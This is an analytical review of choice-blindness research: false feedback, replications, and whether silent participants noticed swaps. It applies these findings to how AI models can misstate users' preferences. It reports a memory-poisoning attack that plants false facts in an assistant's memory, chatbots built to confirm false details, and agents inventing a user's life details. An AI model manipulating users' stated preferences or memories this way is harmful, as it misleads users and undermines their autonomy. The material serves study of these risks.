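The Lund researchers explain these changes through self-perception theory, the idea, already present in Johansson's thesis, that people interpret their own behaviour much as an observer would. If a participant opposes a policy and the tablet shows that she supports it, she has no reason to suspect the tablet, so she accepts the answer as hers. Asked why she supports the policy, she thinks of arguments in its favour. From the mark on the screen and her own reasoning, she infers that she does support it. When the question comes up again, she draws on both that inference and what remains of her original opinion, and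 gives an answer between the two. Strandberg and colleagues note that answers given a few minutes later were roughly midway between the original and the false one. They regard the shift as a reasonable response to strange evidence.

The evidence is strongest for the first and last steps. The researchers can be confident that the false feedback caused the later changes because they chose at random which answers to alter. They could only observe, not control, whether people accepted the feedback. They did randomly assign people to explain their answers or not, but the results, already described, were uncertain. If people talk themselves into a view, those who talk for longer might also change more. In the second policy experiment, explanations lasted from 36 seconds to more than four minutes, but their length made no detectable difference to how much people who had accepted a false answer changed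 their views.

Among people who corrected the false answer, those who spent longer on it before correcting it moved slightly further towards it. The researchers had the impression that some had begun to argue for the false position before changing course. People who hesitated may also have been less sure of their original opinion.

Nobody has observed the inference itself, and a changed answer could have other causes. A participant who remembers the false answer may repeat it to be consistent, especially if only a few minutes have passed. Strandberg and colleagues also raise the possibility that she feels committed to a position she has defended in front of someone. A false answer can affect memory too. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The researchers then altered some of the answers and discussed them with the participants.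 When participants had accepted a false answer, their memory of the film matched it in 68% of cases on a later questionnaire. The same might happen to someone's memory of what she wanted, although the experiment tested only memory of a film.

According to self-perception theory, it should matter a great deal whether people believe the false answer is their own. Olson, Artenie and colleagues tested whether this belief is necessary in *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*. They asked 145 students about experiential avoidance, the tendency to avoid unpleasant experiences even when they might be useful. One group explained their real answers to three questions. A second group explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered to show less avoidance, and 80% did not notice. A third group explained similarly altered answers that they knew were hypothetical.

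A week later, both groups that had explained altered answers reported less avoidance on those three questions, and the researchers found no large difference between the groups. With 145 people in three groups, they could have missed a moderate difference. Olson and colleagues propose that two processes are involved, one that depends on believing the answer is one's own and another that comes from arguing for an answer, even someone else's. There is some evidence for each, since people in the policy experiments also shifted after only acknowledging a false answer. If the proposal is right, an assistant could change what a user wants without misstating her preference, by asking her to make the case for an alternative.

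The students' answers to other questions about avoidance did not change, nor did their reported life satisfaction or depression. As with the American voters, the effect was limited to the answers the researchers had altered.

Another possible explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their opinions and behaviour conflict. They may change their opinions to relieve it. Johansson and colleagues preferred self-perception because, in another of their experiments, participants' pupils widened when they detected a swap but not when they missed one, which suggested that an undetected swap caused no conflict. Grassi and colleagues have since reported pupil evidence that some people notice a swap without saying so, which weakens that argument.

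## Replications, limits and the objection that people notice but stay silent

Most of the evidence so far comes from one group in Lund. Researchers in several other countries have since repeated the experiments, and each time some participants did not report swaps. The proportion varies widely, and Grassi and colleagues argue that many of those who say nothing have noticed the swap.

### Repeating the experiment outside Lund

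In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants in Singapore chose between faces on a screen and typed their reasons. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) at Maastricht University tested adolescents with pictures of things such as classroom chairs, and younger children with toys. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) secretly changed the scores people had given to faces. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) compared sad faces with neutral ones at a Chinese university. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* combined street interviews in Buenos Aires with a web survey.

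| Study | Participants | Material | Detected at once | Detected in total or on later questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* | 32 adults | Faces | 16.9% of swaps | 75% of participants caught at least one |
| Sauerland and colleagues | 87 adolescents | Classroom chairs | About 10% | About 56% |
| Sauerland and colleagues | 117 children | Toys | 51–57% | 55–65% |
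| Wang and colleagues | 60 students | Neutral faces | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 60 students | Sad faces | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| Sagana and colleagues | 88 adults, mostly students | Scores given to faces | 40.5% | No reliable figure |
| *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* | 56 adults, in person | Political answers | 40% | No figure |
| *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* | 2,472 people, online | Political answers | 45% | No figure |
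| Grassi and colleagues | 41 adults | Colour photographs | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| Grassi and colleagues | 23 adults | Faces | 59.8% | 71.7% |

The 13% from the first experiment is near the bottom of the range of detection rates. Some of the spread comes from how researchers counted detections. In the Argentine web survey, researchers asked people whether they would like to change each answer they were shown and counted every yes to an altered answer as a detection, although some people may have just changed their minds. In Singapore and Maastricht, participants had to mention the alteration without being asked.

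The later figures need even more care. At the end of the Singapore experiment, the researchers told participants that there had been two groups and that only one had seen swapped faces. Of the 32 participants, 26 placed themselves in that group. Everyone had in fact seen swaps, so there was no control group to show how often people would give this answer by guessing. The Maastricht researchers told adolescents a similar story but also had them identify the swapped pair, and did not count anyone who named a pair that had not been swapped. Their figure of 56% is therefore harder to dismiss, although some pupils may have guessed correctly because there were only five pairs to choose from.

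The gap between 10% and 56% could mean that many adolescents noticed the wrong chair and kept quiet, or that the question made them reconsider what they had seen. Younger children showed hardly any gap. When an adult pulled the wrong toy out of a box, about half of them told her immediately. At the end, each child was given the eraser they had turned down earlier as a present, and again about half objected.

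### What makes an objection more likely

People object more often when they were sure of their choice, as Grassi and colleagues found in both of their experiments. In the Argentine street interviews, the detection rate was about 26 percentage points higher for the strongest opinions than for the mildest.

People also object more as an experiment goes on, especially once they have caught a swap. But in Singapore, 7 of the 12 people who objected to a swap let at least one later swap pass, and only one person objected to all five. These people knew that something was wrong with the task and had already shown that they were willing to say so.

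How often people notice a swap also depends on the material. Wang and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, either both sad or both neutral. Participants caught about half as many swaps between sad faces as between neutral ones. Other raters had found the sad faces less attractive (2.3 out of 9, compared with 4.3). Participants also mentioned fewer details, such as eyes or eyebrows, when explaining choices between sad faces. The researchers suggest that people study an unappealing face less closely and so have less to compare with the swapped one. In a second experiment, with 60 other students, happy faces made no difference to how many swaps participants caught.

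Evidence on similarity is mixed. Similarity had no effect on the adolescents choosing chairs, or on people choosing between photographs in the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues. In their second experiment, people objected much less often when the two faces were about equally attractive.

Most experiments have failed to show that people pay more attention when a choice has consequences. Sauerland and colleagues told half of the adolescents that their headmaster would use their choices when buying new equipment for the school. Detection was about the same whether or not pupils believed this. The prospect of winning money also made no difference in the German experiment with photographs, though participants there described themselves as highly motivated with or without it. But Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands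 of chocolate. Long experience with the options may help people notice swaps more than being told that a choice is important.

Researchers have had little success in predicting who will object. In Singapore, gender, reliance on intuition and scores on puzzles with tempting wrong answers made no measurable difference. Those puzzle scores had predicted corrections in the Swedish policy experiments, but the Singapore researchers had only 32 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect. Women corrected more altered answers than men in the Argentine web survey, but not in the street interviews.

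### Forgetting is not enough

A simple explanation for choice blindness is that people forget what they chose, or that the false information overwrites the memory. Sagana and colleagues tested this. Participants rated how sympathetic they found 20 faces on a scale from 1 to 10. The computer then showed each face again with its score and asked for reasons in half of the cases. Three of the scores were wrong by three points, and participants objected to 40.5% of these false scores.

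A few minutes later, the researchers revealed that they had altered some scores and asked participants to recall their original ones. People recalled 46.2% of the altered scores exactly, compared with 45.8% of the unaltered ones. Those who had let a false score pass recalled 42.7% exactly, compared with 52.3% for those who had objected, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Hardly anyone gave the false score as their own. The alterations did have some effect on recall, since recalled scores differed from the originals by about half a point on average after an alteration and a quarter of a point without one.

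Most people who accepted a false score therefore still remembered the real one. The researchers acknowledge that some may have rated the face again instead of remembering their score. Participants were also trying to recall their scores after learning that some had been wrong. And a person can recall a score when asked without having had it in mind when the wrong one appeared.

Alternatively, participants may have noticed the false score and said nothing, in which case they would also have remembered the real one. The researchers could not rule this out because participants found the final questionnaire confusing.

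### Photographs, pupils and silent participants

Grassi and colleagues designed their first experiment to give participants who noticed a swap but stayed silent several chances to reveal that they had noticed. Each of the 41 participants saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. On 16 trials they also rated the chosen photograph and their confidence, and later explained their choice aloud. On eight of these 16, at fixed points from trial 7 to trial 29, the computer showed them the photograph they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen.

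The photograph stayed on the screen for five seconds before participants had to speak. Meanwhile, an eye tracker measured one pupil, because pupils widen when people are surprised. An experimenter was in the room, but nobody encouraged participants to check their choices. After the last trial, the researchers asked whether anything about the experiment had seemed special. They then explained the swaps, gave participants a questionnaire, and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

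Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps as they happened. Adding the swaps they picked out later brought the total to 92.1%. They later identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass without any sign of noticing. They were correct in 90% of their picks, so they were not marking pairs at random. Ten people never objected during the task, yet they later reported about as many swaps as everyone else. Eight objected every time, and the other 23 objected to only some swaps.

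The answers to the opening question are especially valuable because participants gave them before anyone had mentioned swaps. Thirty of the 41 said that pictures had changed, including some who had never objected during the task. When the Lund researchers asked similar opening questions after the card experiment in 2005, they got only one new report.

The pupil measurements, which were usable for 35 people, gave a similar result. Pupils were wider after a swap than after an ordinary trial, whether or not the participant objected. From pupil size, the researchers could tell swaps from ordinary trials 65.5% of the time, but they could not tell at all whether a participant would object to a swap. If silent participants had usually missed the swap, their pupils should have looked more like those on ordinary trials.

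In the second experiment, the researchers tested 23 people using black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in most earlier work. Participants objected to 59.8% of swaps at the time, but later identified only 20 (29%) of the 68 they had let pass. They also made more wrong picks. Their pupils still widened on swaps they never reported.

The low figure of 29% is somewhat less damaging to the argument than it looks. Unfamiliar faces with neutral expressions are hard to remember, and participants in this experiment later picked out only 53% of the swaps they had objected to aloud. Since they forgot nearly half of the swaps they had certainly noticed, failing to pick one out is weak evidence that they had missed it.

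### Why people said nothing

In the first experiment, participants' reasons for keeping quiet depended on whether they had objected to any swaps. Of 13 people who had objected to some swaps and explained their silence about others, 11 said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven blamed a fault in the experiment (they could give several reasons). One participant said at the sixth swap that she had sometimes suspected a mismatch but had not been certain until then. Others spoke up at the second swap and mentioned the first, which they had let pass to see whether it would happen again before blaming the computer.

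Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. One reacted to the first two swaps with obvious surprise, saying "Huh? I did not choose that", and then explained why she had chosen it.

Grassi and colleagues describe such people as confabulating, but that word normally implies sincerity. A participant who knows she chose the other picture, but gives reasons for this one because she thinks the task requires it, is more like someone arguing an assigned side in a debate. Her explanation isn't evidence either way about whether she can introspect. On a recording, though, she might sound the same as a participant who believed what she was saying.

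Some participants did not care much either way. One called the decision "50:50", and another said both pictures looked similar but the one now on the screen was more vivid. Both later identified the swap correctly. They had noticed it and found the new picture acceptable.

### How far the objection reaches

The researchers call their evidence of covert detection conclusive. Their case is strong for photographs on a computer, but their experiment made swaps easier to notice in several ways, so it is much less clear how much of the silence in the earlier experiments covert detection can explain.

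The experiment used a computer rather than sleight of hand. A person who sees the wrong picture on a screen can assume that she pressed the wrong key, but a person holding a card that she has just watched the experimenter slide across the table cannot explain the mismatch that way. Grassi and colleagues accept that people would have different reasons for staying silent in the card version. They suggest that people might distrust their memory or hesitate to accuse the experimenter, and see no reason why covert detection should occur only on computers. That is plausible, but they did not test it. A trick good enough to make people distrust their memory might also prevent some of them from noticing the swap.

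Each participant also saw eight swaps, compared with three in 2005, and so had more chances to notice one. The fairest comparison is with the first swap, before anyone could have become suspicious. Only 10 of the 41 participants objected to it at the time. Later, 31 identified it, but by then they had seen up to seven more swaps and heard the explanation. Someone who remembered talking about one photograph, and now saw that she preferred the other, could have inferred that they had been swapped. The researchers acknowledge that such inferences may have inflated the later reports.

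Participants then had five seconds to look at each picture before speaking, and the photographs were more distinctive than faces. This helps explain why more than half of the swaps drew an immediate objection. The 83% figure applies to the remaining swaps in an experiment where people were already noticing most of them, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the accepted swaps people noticed in the card experiment. Across both their experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the unreported swaps, but that average combines 83% for photographs with 29% for faces, and most choice blindness experiments have used faces.

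The pupil data are weakest for swaps that participants never reported, which are the trials needed to show what happens when people truly miss a swap. The first experiment produced only 16 such trials with usable recordings, from 11 people. Pupils were slightly wider on those trials than on ordinary ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The second experiment had more of these trials, and pupils did widen on them. This could mean that participants noticed the swap and later forgot it, or that their pupils responded to a mismatch they were never aware of.

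Grassi and colleagues describe a 2023 study by the Lund group with a similar result. Participants' pupils were wider on swaps they didn't report than on ordinary trials, though not as wide as when they objected. The Lund researchers thought that the task had required more mental effort and that participants remained unaware of the swap. In the Argentine web survey, people were likewise less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they left them unchanged, which the researchers called "unconscious detection". But one would also expect lower confidence from people who noticed the alteration and let it stand. Neither pupil size nor confidence ratings can establish whether a person knew about the change.

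### People who are looking for swaps still miss some

The best answer to the objection comes from an experiment in which participants had no reason to keep quiet. Vogel (2024) reports it in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, a doctoral thesis supervised by members of the Lund group. In the online experiment, 200 people chose between faces. Eight of the faces that came back were not the ones they had chosen, and participants could reject them by pressing a button. The half who knew nothing about the swaps missed 58% of them, and the half who knew about the swaps and had instructions to catch them still missed 24%.

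Politeness cannot explain that 24%, and neither can a belief that the swaps were part of the experiment and should be played along with. Careless clicking may explain some of it, because people take part in online studies for money and nobody watches them. If it explains only a little, the uninformed group probably failed to notice between 24% and 58% of their swaps, since people who are not looking for swaps presumably overlook at least as many as people who are. Covert detection could then account for up to about three fifths of the unreported swaps in this experiment. The true share is probably lower, because the instructions must also have made the informed group look harder.

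Participants in both groups were also more likely to choose a face they had wrongly accepted as their choice when they saw the same pair again. Grassi and colleagues suspect that such shifts come from people knowingly changing their minds and then forgetting. That explanation is less plausible for people told to report every swap, though those who missed one may have had a weaker preference to begin with.

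Brain scans are another way to look for silent noticing. Vogel scanned 57 people during a similar task. When they caught a swap, activity rose in regions associated with reward, memory and reasoning. When they failed to report one, no region became more active than usual. If they had noticed the swap but stayed silent, at least some of the activity seen when they reported one should have appeared, so this result favours the Lund interpretation. Grassi and colleagues cite the same experiment to support their own view, arguing that swaps activated regions involved in surprise and in monitoring errors.

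A separate analysis of the scans is more ambiguous. While people silently explained a choice they had not made, they showed more activity than usual in brain regions involved in understanding other people, and in separate regions involved in checking memories. Vogel suggests the brain may be dealing with a conflict between a true memory of the choice and a false belief about it. A sceptic could reply that some of these people were partly aware of what had happened.

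### Trusting the experimenter

A participant who sees the wrong picture may well conclude that the mistake was her own if the experimenter seems competent. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested this in three experiments with faces, using three swaps in 15 trials (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 2025).

In the first, with 77 students, a fake Windows error message interrupted the task for two of the three groups. An actor playing the experimenter came to fix it. He was self-assured with one group and admitted to the other that he didn't really know how to deal with such errors. Before the interruption, all groups had detected similar numbers of swaps. At the first swap afterwards, 44% of the group with the incompetent experimenter objected, compared with 11% of the group with the competent one and 13% of the uninterrupted group. By the last swap,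 the groups no longer differed significantly.

In the second experiment, the actor posed as another participant and chatted with 41 students in the waiting room, either praising or criticizing the laboratory. A quarter of those who heard criticism objected to the first swap, compared with none of those who heard praise. The third experiment, with 442 people online, used only a welcome message that made the research team sound experienced or inexperienced, which had a small effect on responses to the first swap. In both experiments, the difference faded after the first swap.

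Participants who doubted the experimenters may have noticed more swaps, or may only have become more willing to report them. In the second and third experiments, they also claimed slightly more often that an unswapped face was wrong, which suggests that they needed less evidence before objecting. Marchant and colleagues propose that a swap produces a faint and unreliable sense of error, which people report only if it is strong enough. In their account, the strength required depends on how likely a mistake seems and how awkward it would be to mention one. They suspect that their actor mainly changed how likely a mistake seemed, but they cannot rule out an effect on awkwardness.

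This account suggests that "noticed" and "did not notice" are too simple as categories. A person with a vague feeling that something is off might dismiss it if she trusts the experimenter and report it if she doesn't. If someone later tells her there were swaps, she may remember the feeling and sincerely say that she had noticed. That could explain why all the participants in the German experiment with photographs claimed afterwards to have noticed the swaps.

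Awkwardness has been hard to measure directly. If people keep quiet to please the experimenter, those with a strong need for approval should object less often, but Sauerland and colleagues found no such relationship among adolescents. *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024), which Hall and Johansson worked on, tested 18 autistic and 32 non-autistic adults with five swapped faces. Earlier research had found autistic people less inclined to go along with others, so if social pressure causes the silence, they should object more. Participants explained each choice by ticking boxes. One box read "I did not intend to choose this face", and the experimenter had pointed it out beforehand in case they chose the wrong face by mistake.

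The two groups detected about the same number of swaps, so the researchers concluded that choice blindness does not merely reflect social pressure. But neither group caught more than two of the five swaps on average, and the researchers note that with so few detections a difference might not have shown up. The groups were also small. And participants may stay silent for reasons other than pressure to please. They may think they clicked on the wrong card, for example, and autistic participants are presumably as likely as anyone else to think so.

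The box is perhaps more informative. It let people easily report a wrong face without accusing anybody, but they seldom used it. That fits better with people failing to notice than with people noticing and being too polite to say so.

### Not noticing and going along with it

The evidence indicates that some people miss swaps even when they are looking for them, while others notice and stay silent. The proportions depend heavily on the material and the setting. Nobody has measured them for the card trick or the supermarket study, but more people probably noticed than objected.

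For the traveller, the main difference is whether she still knows what she wanted. If she sees that the assistant has written "hotel B" and decides it is not worth arguing about, she still knows that she wanted hotel A. She can book it herself, bring the matter up later, or take hotel B because either would do. If she never notices the change, she has no reason to do any of this. She makes her next decision with a false belief about what she wants, and the Lund experiments suggest that she may begin to want hotel B.

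Many people fall between missing the mismatch and knowingly staying silent about it, because they notice it but blame themselves. Someone who thinks she pressed the wrong key still knows what she preferred, but someone who decides she misremembered her choice no longer does, and may end up in the same position as a person who noticed nothing.

People who correct an altered answer often don't realise that someone else altered it. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, the experiment with the kidnapping film, participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, but only 3 of the 54 realised at the time that someone had tampered with their answers, and another five said so afterwards. Most of the others who made corrections blamed themselves, as people in the moral survey had. In the Buenos Aires interviews, nobody suspected a trick. A user who corrects an assistant but blames herself for the error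 restores her own preference but has no reason to check what the assistant tells her next.

A record of the conversation does not show whether a user who stayed silent missed the switch or noticed it. A company that counted objections would class both travellers as satisfied with hotel B, and a developer who collected their stated reasons would have two plausible explanations for a choice that neither traveller made. Asking users afterwards would identify some who had noticed, but the German results with faces suggest that it would miss many others who noticed at the time and later forgot.

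## Where a conversation with an assistant could alter a stated preference

The experimenters needed hidden cards, double-ended jars or glued paper to misrepresent what someone had chosen. An assistant routinely restates what its users want. It can get this wrong when it paraphrases or summarises what a user has said, draws on stored notes about her, writes on her behalf, or shops or negotiates for her.

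No published experiment appears to have secretly replaced a user's own stated preference during a live conversation with an assistant, though a few come close. Wu swapped labellers' choices between two AI responses, but the labellers were judging text, not telling an assistant what they wanted. In *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making*, a chatbot gave some participants a recommendation that partly conflicted with the attitude to risk they had stated. The researchers altered the recommendation, not the preference, and the same chatbot also repeated a question and gave a reply that did not fit the conversation. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human, and the researchers then assigned them a partner at random, which overrides a choice without misstating it.

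The evidence therefore comes from related experiments, most of which measured something other than a swapped preference. How well each experiment applies to a conversation with an assistant depends on what the user can see and what she can check afterwards.

| Where it happens | What the user sees | What record survives | Closest laboratory condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or summary | The assistant's version of what she said | Her own words, earlier in the conversation | A swap trial in which the participant could look back at her original choice |
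| Stored memory | A suggestion that relies on a note she may never have read | The note, and the old conversation if she kept it | A swap trial held weeks after the choice |
| Text in her name | A draft she can edit | The final text, and any notes of her own | Altered survey answers that participants read aloud and explained |
| Shopping or negotiation | The purchase or the deal | Her instructions, and a log of what the assistant did if the service provides one | None that is close, because she never chose between the options herself |

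### Paraphrases and summaries

The sentence "since you preferred hotel B" is a false paraphrase, and it resembles a swap trial more closely than anything else an assistant does. The main difference is that the traveller can check it against her own message, which stays as she wrote it. In the moral survey, looking back at the page did not help because the researchers had changed it.

Some false paraphrases are easy to catch because the speaker knows what really happened. In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025), people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, tried software that turned their words into fuller sentences. One man entered "I go to London for to eat, and it is awesome." The system mistook "to eat" for "Eid" and wrote a summary saying he had a memorable time celebrating the festival in London. He called the result "weird" and was much happier with a revised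 version that mentioned sushi.

People also catch subtler changes when the subject is their own life. The participants in *Rewriting the Self* (2026) had an AI retell their personal stories in a more helpful light, and could then edit the result. They changed wording that did not sound like them and claims that went further than they would. One explained an edit by saying "I don't feel confident saying that." Another complained that the AI had removed the "jagged parts" of her story, which she considered essential. But these participants knew that the AI was rewriting their words and had a reason to read closely, and their edits show only the distortions they caught.

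How often summaries distort their source depends heavily on the model. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested several older or smaller models on product reviews. Most changed the framing of about 15% of the reviews, for example from positive to neutral, and one changed 34.5%. Such changes can affect decisions. In an experiment described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's more positive summary of a review than after reading the review itself. But these were summaries of other people's opinions, and the readers had no earlier statement of their own to compare them with. The figures don't show how often a current assistant misstates what its user has asked for.

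### Remembered preferences

Some assistants keep notes about a user and use them in later conversations. Suppose the traveller's assistant has wrongly noted that she likes to stay in the centre. When she asks about hotels in another city months later, it suggests only central ones, and nothing on the screen shows that the suggestions are based on a mistake. If the assistant mentions the note, she has to check it against her memory, unless she can find the old conversation.

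A user will probably remember less about a choice she made several months ago than a laboratory participant remembers about one made a few minutes ago. The closest evidence on whether an assistant could also change what she remembers concerns memories of events.

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched a silent film of an armed robbery. Three quarters of them then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Participants answered on a form, to a chatbot that only read out the questions, or to a chatbot built on a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and elaborate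 on them. When someone confirmed the false detail, the language-model chatbot told them they were correct and explained why the camera might matter to the investigation.

In a later test, participants who had used this chatbot gave false answers on 36.4% of the five details, compared with 26.8% for the simpler chatbot, 21.6% for the form and 10.8% for people who had gone straight to the test. A week later, the first group's rate was still about 37%, and they remained more confident in their false memories than the people who had gone straight to the test, whose own rate had nearly doubled to 20.4%. The gap between these two groups had therefore shrunk from about 26 percentage points to 16.

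The questions that misled these participants have the same form as the one the traveller received. Asking what appealed to her about hotel B assumes she chose it, just as asking where the robbers left the car assumes they had one.

A chatbot can also mislead people about something they have read. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article, sometimes followed by a summary or a discussion with a chatbot. A misleading summary increased false memories, and a misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that the researchers tested memory immediately and that the article had no particular relevance to the participants' lives. People usually know more about their own wishes than about such an article or a robbery they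 half-watched, so these results may overstate how easily an assistant could change someone's memory of what she wanted.

Errors in stored notes can also come from outside the conversation. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes attacks that plant false information in an assistant's long-term memory. In its example, a user asks for help with a cancelled flight a month after the attack, and the assistant directs her to the attacker's chosen contact with no sign that anything is wrong. An attacker could plant a false preference in the same way, and the user would have no conversation to check it against because she never stated it.

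### Text written in the user's name

Researchers have studied writing assistants more than any of the other cases. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds wrote with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue for one side. It ran on GPT-3, a language model that came before ChatGPT.

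People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that it is good, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness does not fully explain this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect persisted among those who took their time. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unassisted writers. Few noticed the slant, with only 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's suggestions calling them unbalanced, and 30% of those whose views did not.

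This experiment fits gradual reshaping better than a preference swap. The researchers did not ask for people's opinions beforehand, in case stating them made people less willing to change, so the assistant had no stated view to replace. At the end, they asked what participants had thought before the task, and those answers also leaned slightly towards the assistant's side. Some participants may have misremembered their earlier opinion or wanted to appear consistent.

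Mor Naaman, who worked on the experiment, has since found similar effects with other topics. The new study, published in March 2026, covered standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American reported that participants again tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views, and that warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Suggestions capture a writer's attention while she is still working out what to say, and when she rewrites one in her own tone, with her own experiences, its framing becomes part of her reasoning. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, but if that explanation is right, a writer who rereads her text may be unable to tell which ideas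 were hers.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, did record people's opinions first. It asked 1,501 British adults to each rate their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100, and to list their reasons and write a paragraph of at least 100 words for each proposal. A mid-2025 version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the participant's own paragraph. Participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion, and then choose between the two versions.

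Writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and most of the edits were small. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases, and about half the time they said this was because it reflected their opinion better. But more than 10,000 other people, who read the paragraphs without knowing who had written them, judged writers who had the AI's help to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, almost 8 points more confident, and less angry. Writers had said they would mostly welcome clearer writing, but most did not want to seem more extreme.

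The differences were greatest when the AI had only a rating or a list of reasons, but they remained when it was asked to rewrite or improve the writer's whole paragraph. In everyday use, people often give an assistant a few notes and never write a version of their own. The assistant's draft is then the only full record of their opinion, and they have nothing to compare it with.

In a follow-up with 669 writers, some saw a warning that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the draft or preferred it to their own. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept such changes. This goes a little too far, because a writer could believe a general warning and still not notice that a particular sentence is exaggerated.

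The change was also modest, since these assistants made people sound somewhat surer of a view they already held, whereas the researchers in the Swedish election study often reversed people's answers. A writer might reasonably accept a slight overstatement to get a clearer paragraph. Still, the experiment shows that asking people to approve a draft is a weak check on whether it says what they think.

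### Shopping and bargaining for the user

An assistant that acts alone may never restate the user's preference to her. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which develops Claude, set up a small marketplace where AI agents bought and sold its employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to bargain. The agents then negotiated with each other, with $100 to spend for each employee, without consulting the employees or asking them to approve a deal.

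Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The employees did not know about the comparison. When the same item sold more than once, an Opus agent got $2.68 more for it as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The median price in the market was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

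Employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Ratings averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Employees were not significantly more satisfied with the Opus deals either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

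Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but not conclusively. Fairness was in the middle of the scale, so ratings of deals that favoured opposite sides could cancel out, and an average near 4 does not prove that each deal seemed fair. A few dollars may also have mattered little to people who were trading with colleagues and enjoying the experiment. A price can be fair without being the best the seller could have got.

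The experiment concerned the quality of the bargaining, not changes in what people wanted. But other incidents show how an agent can depart from a user's wishes without anyone intending it. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had inferred his taste correctly but failed to infer that he didn't need a second one. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a dog, invented details about its user's life, including a recent move to a new home.

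The employee with two snowboards could hardly miss the mistake. A bad price or an ignored instruction is much harder to notice. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining got no significantly better results than those who did not, even though Anthropic thought the agents generally followed instructions well, so a user can't tell from the final price alone whether her agent bargained as she asked. If the traveller had told an agent to find her a quiet hotel and it had booked hotel B, she could check the booking against her instructions, but she wouldn't know which quiet hotels it had passed over.

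### How chat differs from the laboratory

The transcript is the most obvious protection in chat, but it helps only users who think to check it. In the experiment by Sagana and colleagues, people who accepted false scores often still remembered the real ones, so having the right information was not enough to make them object.

Strong personal stakes should also help people notice a changed answer. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers altered people's answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, and participants detected almost all the changes. Yet people often accepted reversed answers about religion and morality, which also matter to them. Perhaps people notice more easily when they have a definite fact to remember. Someone knows whether she cheated, while her view on whether religion is a force for good may depend on what she considers when answering.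 If so, an assistant would have trouble convincing a vegetarian that she eats meat, but less trouble convincing her that she had wanted a lively neighbourhood.

Long conversations could make detection harder. Laboratory swaps usually follow the choice by seconds or minutes, whereas a user may work with an assistant for hours and make dozens of small decisions. The user then has more time to forget a choice, and the message stating it is further up the page. In the laboratory, though, people objected more as an experiment went on, because each swap made them more suspicious. A single false statement among many accurate ones would give a user little reason for suspicion. None of these experiments tested how a conversation's length affects detection.

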